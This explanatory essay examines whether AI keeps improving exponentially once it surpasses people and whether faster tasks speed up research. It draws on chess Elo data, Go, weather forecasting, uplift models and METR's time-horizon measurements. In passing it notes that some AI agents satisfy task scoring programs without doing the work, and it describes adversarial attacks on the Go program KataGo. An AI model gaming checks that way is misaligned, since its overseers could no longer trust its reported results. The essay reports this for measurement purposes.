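# Does AI improve exponentially at the tasks it masters, and does its speed make research faster?

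## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as playing chess, recognising faces or writing software. Computers already outperform people at some of this work. A common informal claim says that once they do so at a task, they become exponentially better at it and do it in fractions of a second, so research as a whole accelerates. The wording has no known author, but similar claims are easy to find. In a keynote at a 2023 conference of Silverchair, a company that runs platforms for scholarly publishers, the speaker discussed computers' victories at chess and Go and then predicted a "period of hyper-acceleration". *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes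 AI systems as "becoming exponentially more powerful" and as beginning to automate their own development.

The claim runs four statements together:

1. After machines pass people at a task, their performance goes on growing exponentially.
2. The machines finish the task in a fraction of a second.
3. When tasks within research get faster, research gets faster.
4. Faster research keeps accelerating, because better AI is among its products.

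Any of these can be true while another is false. A pocket calculator multiplies in a fraction of a second but is no better at it than it was decades ago. A laboratory can analyse its data in a minute and still wait six months for the next batch. Research could also reach twice its old pace and stay there.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the claim is that improvement compounds. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity, including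 machine design. A program that beats people only at Go would not start the process. The everyday claim starts from mastery of a single task, so it is a stronger claim than Good's. Good's argument also doesn't establish how fast the machines would improve, because each one might take longer to design than the one before.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced the exponential curve to this argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade. By that estimate, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. (The sum works if each decade counts at the rate reached by its end: 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth.) Kurzweil then imagined a thousand scientists,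 each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. Here Kurzweil infers fast research from fast thought alone, leaving out everything a scientist has to wait for.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the book. The world does not speed up along with the mind, and whether this matters depends on what holds progress back. An earlier short text by Bostrom, also titled *Superintelligence* (2009), proposes that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting the development of civilisation. If so, faster minds mean faster progress almost by definition. The writer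 Kevin Kelly disagrees. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, Kelly thinks that slower processes would soon limit faster thought, so it could not speed up progress very much. The version of Bostrom's 2009 text on the website Edge credits an artificial neuron with a millionfold speed advantage over a biological one, but adds that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter even more.

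### Linear, exponential and S-shaped growth

In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in every period, and linearly when the same amount is added. In everyday speech, "exponentially" often just means "a lot". If two quantities start at 100, and one gains 10 units a year while the other gains 10%, they are still fairly close after ten years, at 200 and 259. After fifty years they are at 600 and about 11,700. The second quantity doubles every seven years or slightly more. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2% a year, doubling takes 35 years.

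Real quantities usually approach a ceiling, so their growth follows an S-curve. In the logistic curve, the textbook example, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at nine tenths of its original rate, which is hard to distinguish in noisy data from pure exponential growth. At half the ceiling the rate has halved, and near the top it is close to zero. Early measurements that fit an exponential are therefore weak evidence about where growth will level off.

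Kurzweil accepted this for any single technology. Each method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth until its potential runs out. *One Half an Argument*, his reply to a critic on the same Edge website, describes the long exponential as a cascade of S-curves, with a new method taking over as the old one levels off. This claim is about technology as a whole, and it holds only if a new method arrives each time. It doesn't show that progress on a particular task will stay exponential, especially if the task has a maximum score.

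A high level of performance is also different from a high growth rate. Suppose one system scores 1,000 on some open-ended scale and improves by 1% a year, while another scores 10 and doubles every year. The second starts far behind but overtakes the first within seven years. "Better than any human" and "in a fraction of a second" both describe levels, so we can't infer from them how fast the system is improving, or whether it is improving at all.

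Compounding, unlike exponential growth, requires the growth rate itself to rise, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil's essay reports this pattern in computer speed per dollar, which it says doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. But Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a system can feed its output back into its own growth and still double only at regular intervals. It adds that any acceleration is always part of an S-curve, in which growth eventually slows.

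### Why the measure matters

Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the measure. Suppose an image-recognition system gets 10% of images wrong, and its error rate halves every year.

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Cases per error | Chance of 50 correct in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 20 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 40 | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 80 | 53% |

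The error rate falls exponentially, halving each year, so the number of cases per error doubles. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and levels off as it approaches 100%. The same improvement can therefore be correctly plotted as slowing gains in accuracy or as exponential growth in cases per error.

Which of them matters depends on how the answers are used. Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology-policy blog at Princeton University, worked through the simplest case, in which a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W. With error rate *e*, the average decision is worth R − *e*(R − W). If people err 10% of the time, the most a machine can add is a tenth of the gap between R and W. Halving the error rate once achieves half of that gain, and halving it again brings the total to three quarters. Over a long period, the benefit looks like a single step up shortly after the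 machine surpasses people, with very little change before or after. The blog presents this as a simple model and acknowledges that a better solution to one task may make other tasks more effective.

The last column of the table shows one way that can happen. When a task takes fifty steps and any error ruins it, a system with 90% accuracy per step almost never finishes, while one with 98.75% finishes more than half the time (assuming errors are independent). In such tasks, the small, late gains in accuracy matter most. This also helps explain how an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, can keep doubling while its score on short questions barely moves. The step-function model fits work made up of separate decisions, like sorting photographs, much better than it fits a long proof or a large program.

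### Better, faster, cheaper, more

"Better at a task" covers several things that can improve separately. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. For AI, cost matters too, since a cheaper system can run more often and in more copies. A translation program that takes a second is far faster than a human translator, but its speed doesn't show how good the translation is. The everyday claim moves from quality ("exponentially better") to speed ("fractions of a second") in one sentence, as if evidence for one were evidence for the other.

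Adding workers is a poor substitute for speeding them up when the work has to happen in sequence. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

### A researcher's week

The distinctions are hardest to draw when a fast task is only part of a job. A researcher might work 40 hours a week, with 20 spent on coding and data analysis and 20 on everything else, including reading, meetings, planning experiments and writing up. An AI tool makes the coding and data analysis four times faster but doesn't help with the rest. This even split comes from a workday of four hours of coding and four hours of meetings in a study by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

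Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes the coding four times faster. The task speed-up is 4, but the speed-up for the whole week depends on which work one compares. If the researcher does the same work as before, coding takes 5 hours instead of 20 and the rest still takes 20, so the week shrinks from 40 hours to 25, a speed-up of 1.6. But the researcher will probably fill the freed time. If they still code for 20 hours, they produce four times as much code. Without AI, that output would have taken 80 hours of coding plus 20 of everything else, or 100 hours in all, so the speed-up now looks like 2.5.

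METR's (2026) note on task switching shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures. The old list of tasks understates the gain because it ignores the chance to do more of the work that now takes less time, while the new list overstates it by including work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. METR calls the extreme cases of such work "Cadillac tasks". Getting a single figure requires an assumption about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. In METR's illustration, value is the square root of the product of the two kinds of output. Producing four times the code and the same amount of everything else therefore multiplies the week's value by √4 = 2. This factor is the value uplift.

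People who use these tools report a similar gap between speed and value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median reported speedup was 3x, while the medians on three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. A typical cause of the gap is an interactive data dashboard that would have taken much longer to build without AI but that the project didn't need. These figures are self-reported, and METR has found people overestimating how much time AI saves them.

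Kwa (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa of METR, defines researcher uplift as the factor by which researchers would have to speed up at all their activities to get the same benefit as they get from AI. In the example it is 2, because someone who worked twice as fast at everything would produce twice as much code and twice as much of everything else, and so twice the value. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to a time-warp bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. A tenfold uplift is worth more than ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would often wait for one another.

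Even a researcher in a bubble needs things from outside it, and in AI research the main one is compute, the computing power that runs the experiments. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research needs both ideas and the compute to test them. Tadepalli and Kwa both use a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research progress varies with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If everyone in a laboratory has the week described above and the compute stays the same, the research acceleration is 2 to the power 0.55, or about 1.5. The exponents are rough guesses for one field. Where something like a clinical trial sets the pace, the acceleration could be close to 1.

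| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed-up | Time for one task, with and without AI | 4 |
| Value uplift | Useful output of the person's whole week | 2 |
| Researcher uplift | Equivalent speed-up of the person at everything | 2 |
| Research acceleration | Pace of progress of the whole laboratory | about 1.5 |

Kwa applies the same calculation to Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of working time before AI, Kwa's simplest model converts this increase into a researcher uplift of about 2.8 and a research acceleration of about 1.8. Kwa's best guess for the uplift is closer to 2.5, because AI may write wordier code and some of it may be barely useful. Colleagues at METR think the estimate relies too heavily on one metric.

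Cotra works in the opposite direction, using the overall pace of progress to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, by Cotra's account, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra estimates that to produce that doubling, AI must be speeding up researchers perhaps tenfold. The researchers' speedup must be larger than the models' because part of the models' improvement comes from training compute, which faster researchers do not increase, and because each advance takes more work to find than the last. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

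## Did computers keep improving exponentially after they passed people?

Computers passed people at some tasks long enough ago that we can see what happened afterward. Chess programs passed the best human players about twenty years ago and kept improving at roughly the same pace as before. By one reasonable measure that pace is exponential, but it had already been exponential for decades when the programs passed people. Checkers programs reached perfect play and could not improve further. Weather forecasts have become more accurate slowly, although the computers used to make them became nearly a trillion times more powerful.

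### The Elo scale

Chess has an unusually good record because its rating scale has no top mark. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the scale so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Ratings then adjust to results. According to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, in the magazine Chance, each player has a maximum adjustment, K, and a win between two equally rated players moves their ratings by half of it.

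| Rating lead | Expected score | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 120 | 67% | 2 |
| 240 | 80% | 4 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

The last column, 10^(*d*/400), works like betting odds and doubles with every 120 points of rating. So if a program gains the same number of Elo points each year, its odds against an opponent who stays the same grow exponentially. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 points a year. That raises the odds by about 24% a year, so they double roughly every three years.

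The expected score flattens out. Thompson and colleagues give the best program of July 2021 a rating of 3,547, against a human record of 2,882 (Magnus Carlsen in 2014). By the rating formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in 47 games against that program, and about one point in 460 games against a program rated 400 points higher. The stronger program's odds would be ten times better, but Carlsen would lose nearly every game against either one.

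### Chess ratings before and after the machines won

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one short match does not prove that it had a higher rating than he did. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that computers passed the best human player in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has tested home-computer programs since 1984. Kasparov's rating was then 2,851.

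On the Swedish list, the best program rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,902 in 2006, about 58 points a year. By July 2020 the top rating was 3,558, a further gain of about 47 points a year. Progress was therefore slightly slower after machines passed people, if it changed at all. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats progress from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line with one notable jump, in 2008, worth about four years of normal progress. Part of that jump came from the association's move to faster computers. The ratings show no break at the point where machines overtook people, which makes sense if the gains came from faster processors and better programs, since neither depends on how well people play.

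More recent figures do show a slowdown, at least in Elo. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobbyist's rating list, tests successive versions of Stockfish, the leading free chess program, on the same processor, so any gain comes from the software.

| Time per player, plus a little per move | Gain per year, November 2016 to September 2020 | Gain per year, September 2020 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
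| 8 seconds | 77 | 42 |
| 60 seconds | 55 | 26 |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds | 58 | 25 |

The earlier period includes Stockfish 12, an exceptional release that introduced a neural network to judge positions and added 168 points in the fastest games. Even so, yearly gains in the longer games fell by more than half. This could mean that the programs are improving less or that the scale captures less of their improvement.

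### How draws hide progress

Top programs now draw most of their games against one another. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner has more than nine times as many wins as losses, but it scores only 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 60 Elo points. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports a similar pattern in 27,000 real games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other strong programs. Stockfish won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew the rest, which gave it a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 points.

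Most experts believe chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a perfect program could not be rated far above an opponent that rarely makes a losing mistake. The ratings of top programs would then level off even if the programs kept improving.

Testers get around this by starting games from positions where one side has a clear advantage. Each program plays both sides, and the two games count as a pair. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, compares version 14 (2021) with version 17 (2024). The newer version leads by 72 points from balanced openings and by 164 from unbalanced ones. The project also found that the old version needed about 16 times as much time to play as well as the new one in games of a minute a side, and about 6 times as much in games of ten seconds.

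A sixteenfold gain is four doublings, so over the 38 months between the two releases, the thinking time Stockfish needed to reach a given strength halved every nine or ten months. This was fifteen years after programs passed people. Two versions are too few to show that the growth was steady, but the programs were clearly still improving when the ordinary rating lists showed little improvement. Both releases of 2026 brought further gains. Version 18 won four times as many game pairs as it lost against version 17, according to the Stockfish project, and version 19 won more than three times as many as it lost against version 18.

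The comparison between chess engines and people has become almost impossible to update, because a person would need at least a handful of wins and draws against Stockfish, which could take a very long time to get. Pohl (2026), who runs a well-known rating list, calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because ratings at this level no longer have a realistic human equivalent.

### Better programs or faster computers?

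A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions it reaches. If each side had ten moves to choose from at every turn, looking four moves ahead (two for each side) would mean examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean examining a million. The program would need a hundred times the computing power to look two moves further. Real programs skip most of the possibilities, but the number of positions still multiplies with each extra move, which is why steady improvement has needed exponential growth in computing power.

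Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 242 Elo points with each tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling. They describe this as an exponential input producing a linear output, but the output is linear only on the Elo scale. Ten times the computing power multiplies a program's odds against a given opponent by about four.

Extra computing power also helps less as programs get stronger. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* ran Stockfish 8 against copies of itself with half the thinking time. At the top of the range, halving the time lowered its strength by only 14 points, but near the bottom, where the program could examine only a few thousand positions per move, it lowered it by 335. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* found the same pattern in Komodo Dragon, a rival program. Successive doublings of its thinking time from one second to sixteen seconds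 added 55, 47, 44 and 34 points. Some of this decline is probably due to draws, which become more common with longer thinking time.

How much of the historical progress came from hardware is harder to say. Variation in computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings in Thompson and colleagues' chess data. But programs and computers improved over the same years, so a correlation can credit the computers with gains that came from the programs. (The paper defends a causal reading by pointing to experiments in which engineers gave the same system more computing power and measured the improvement. Those establish that computing power helps. They don't settle its share.)

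A more direct method is to run an old program on a new machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that the old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one. Meanwhile, a good home processor had become about eight times faster. The software improvement was therefore equivalent to five doublings of computing power, while hardware provided three. The paper's own estimate, based on Elo, is that algorithms explain 50–70% of the progress and computing power 30–50%. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ in longer ones.

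Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked at a wider set of problems, including factoring large numbers, scheduling and machine learning. In most of them, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Thompson and colleagues examined five fields and attributed between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance to computing power. The proportions differ, but both hardware and algorithms have contributed substantially in every field studied. Continued improvement isn't automatic, because people have to pay for the hardware and invent the algorithms. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow if computing power stops getting cheaper.

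### Go: a burst of progress and a persistent weakness

Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, best fits the everyday claim of exponential improvement. AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. By the end of 2017, its successor AlphaGo Zero had beaten that version 100–0. A program probably needs a lead of at least 600 Elo points to win a hundred games in a row. By comparison, computer Go has improved by an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s, according to Thompson and colleagues.

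Progress in Go sped up around the time machines passed people, probably because of a new method, neural networks that improved by playing against themselves, combined with a great deal of computing power. Passing people was a result of the speedup, not its cause.

A match in July 2026 also illustrates the gap. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points of territory, and had five hours to think. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported.

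The gap looks much larger in ratings. Thompson and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero at 5,135 and Shin at 3,800, which would give Shin about one win in 2,200 even games. Both descriptions can be right, because a small, reliable advantage in territory is enough to win almost every even game, and two handicap stones can cancel it. In chess, the equivalent handicap is a missing piece. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, Stockfish 11 played 6,000 games without one of its knights against other programs and still performed at a rating of about 2,700, the level of a strong grandmaster.

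A program that is very strong on average can also have glaring weaknesses. Researchers trained programs solely to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, even though they were not good at Go. Their main trick was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect until too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat top programs.

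Fixing the weakness has been hard. KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began training it on such positions in December 2022. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attackers' project page, reports that the new versions beat the original attack but lost to an updated one. In *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers repeated the cycle nine times, training a new attacker and then a new defence against it. The final defender could handle every attack it had met, but a new attacker still won 42% of games, even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tried three kinds of defence, including a different type of neural network, and found that none withstood an attacker that could adapt. KataGo became far stronger in normal games over the same years, so a rising rating is poor evidence that a system's worst mistakes are disappearing.

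### Weather: exponential effort, gradual gains

Weather forecasting has no human champion to compare computers with, but computers took over the calculations long ago. By one estimate in Thompson and colleagues' paper, even the earliest numerical models would have needed about 200,000 people working by hand. The average error in the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell by almost half in 45 years, from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Over a slightly longer period, the agency's computing power grew by 48% a year.

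The physics of the atmosphere makes forecasts hard to improve. A forecast model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times as much computation. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with only a third of a degree less error. Small errors in the starting conditions also grow, at first roughly exponentially, as a forecast runs further ahead. Halving the initial error therefore tends to add a fixed amount of useful forecast time rather than double it.

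Hurricane forecasting recently took a large step forward, which amounted to a gain of one day. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The extra day of warning is very valuable to people who have to evacuate.

### How long machines took to pass through the human range

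A beginner at chess has a rating of around 800, more than 2,000 points below Carlsen's record. By the Elo formula, the beginner would be expected to score one point in about 160,000 games against Carlsen at his peak. According to AI Impacts, computers took about 49 years to progress from beginner level to that peak, and their odds of winning grew exponentially on average over that period. The

starting point, a 1957 program, rests on poor sources. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the equivalent progress in Go at more than 30 years.

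Computers have moved through the range of human skill much faster on some tasks. According to AI Impacts (2020), they took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed recent tests of general-purpose AI and found that systems repeatedly went from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. For example, on a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 39% in late 2023, compared with 65% for specialists with doctorates. Models passed the specialists within about a year.

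These intervals are not strictly comparable, because the chess figure starts with a beginner, whereas the science figure starts with a system that already answered well over a third of the questions correctly. Still, recent systems reached expert level quickly and in many subjects at once, while Deep Blue could only play chess. The intervals show how fast machines reach that level but not what happens afterwards, partly because many of these tests stop being informative soon after machines pass people.

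### Tasks with a ceiling and tasks without one

Checkers has the clearest limit on improvement. The program Chinook became world champion in 1994. Its creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and his colleagues at the University of Alberta later proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and Chinook could no longer lose. A later program might run faster or use less memory, but it cannot get better results against a perfect opponent.

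Image classification has a different kind of ceiling because some of the answers in the test are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's standard test set are mistaken. A program that identified every photograph correctly would therefore score at most about 94%, and a program could score much higher only by reproducing the mistakes. Tests for language models have the same problem. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, have errors in the answer key, and leading models already score over 90%. Scores on such a test will level off even if the systems keep improving.

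Other scales have a maximum score. In protein folding, where programs predict the shape of a molecule, the standard score goes from 0 to 100. Thompson and colleagues found that scores rose by 6.7 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, based on only five data points. The best system had already reached 92, so the trend could continue for little more than one further tenfold increase.

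AI has room to keep improving exponentially at a task when there is always a harder version to attempt, or when better performance still affects the result. Sorting photographs into fixed categories leaves little room for this, but writing software and proving theorems leave a lot, because a system that can handle a small program or a short proof can move on to a larger one.

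## Is the growth in what AI can do today exponential?

AI capability is growing exponentially on the best-known measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that leading AI systems can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently it has doubled about every four. The growth is exponential only when measured in human time. On another widely used scale, the same progress appears as a straight line, or as two straight lines with a break between them.

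### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people on a set of tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest would take a person about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The people attempting them are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's "human time" is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is two hours. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalysed its data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks,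 METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

Next, an AI agent (a model equipped with tools, for example to write and run code) attempts every task about six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and correct those scores. They then fit a curve that predicts success from human time. If *p* is the chance of success, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the curve is

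ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*),

where *t* is the human time in minutes. A more capable system has a higher *a*. The slope *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, because each doubling of the human time lowers the left-hand side, the log-odds, by *b*. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the time horizon is *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*).

Suppose a system has *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6. Then *a*/*b* is 7, and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes.

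| Human time | Log-odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 3.0 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 64 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes (8.5 hours) | −1.2 | 23% |

The numbers are invented, but they resemble those for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which had a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's original tasks. If the next system has *a* = 4.8, its horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes. Every gain of 0.6 in *a* doubles the horizon, so linear gains in *a* produce exponential growth in the horizon, much as linear gains in Elo produce exponential growth in the odds of winning at chess.

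The formula does not include the AI's working time. An agent that finishes a task in five minutes gets the same credit as one that takes five hours, provided both stay within METR's limits. A longer horizon therefore means that the AI can do harder tasks, with difficulty measured by how long the tasks take humans. It doesn't mean that the AI has become faster or that it can work alone for that long.

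A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the 50% average suggests.

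METR also requires each task to be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The people METR times start without background knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who already knew it might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

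### The record from 2019 to May 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. METR suggested that this is because agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. In METR's original figures, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds. By late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours.

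In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the measure by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and correcting others, and the estimated trend since 2023 became steeper.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107–161) | 6.9 times |
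| Revised tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The change came from both ends of the period. On the revised tasks, the estimate for one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A doubling time therefore depends partly on the chosen tasks. Over two years, a doubling time of 89 days would multiply the horizon by about 300, compared with about 13 for a doubling time of 196 days.

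Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Ryan Greenblatt thought the leading models might reach a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but they reached a little over two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 for 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative".

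In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

### Why stronger models are harder to measure

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the revised collection had only 31 that took longer. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. When a model completes nearly everything else, its horizon depends on a few long tasks of uncertain length, and one more success or failure can move it by hours.

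The effect shows in Opus 4.6's interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra warned against taking the central figure literally. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours on the January tasks unreliable. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart "might be obsolete soon". Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. If four people each attempt a 40-hour task, METR pays for four weeks of skilled work to get one data point, and some of the four may fail.

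The growth rate is easier to estimate than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is to be expected, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor moves the whole line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope.

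An error that grew with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, and the estimated horizons of recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### METR's November 2026 update

In November, METR published new results for public models on tasks far longer than those in the earlier collection, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling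 time, about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. It falls between the two figures from January's revised tasks, so the new result gives no clear sign that doubling times are still shrinking.

The update also covered tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did badly on them. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

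The likely reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

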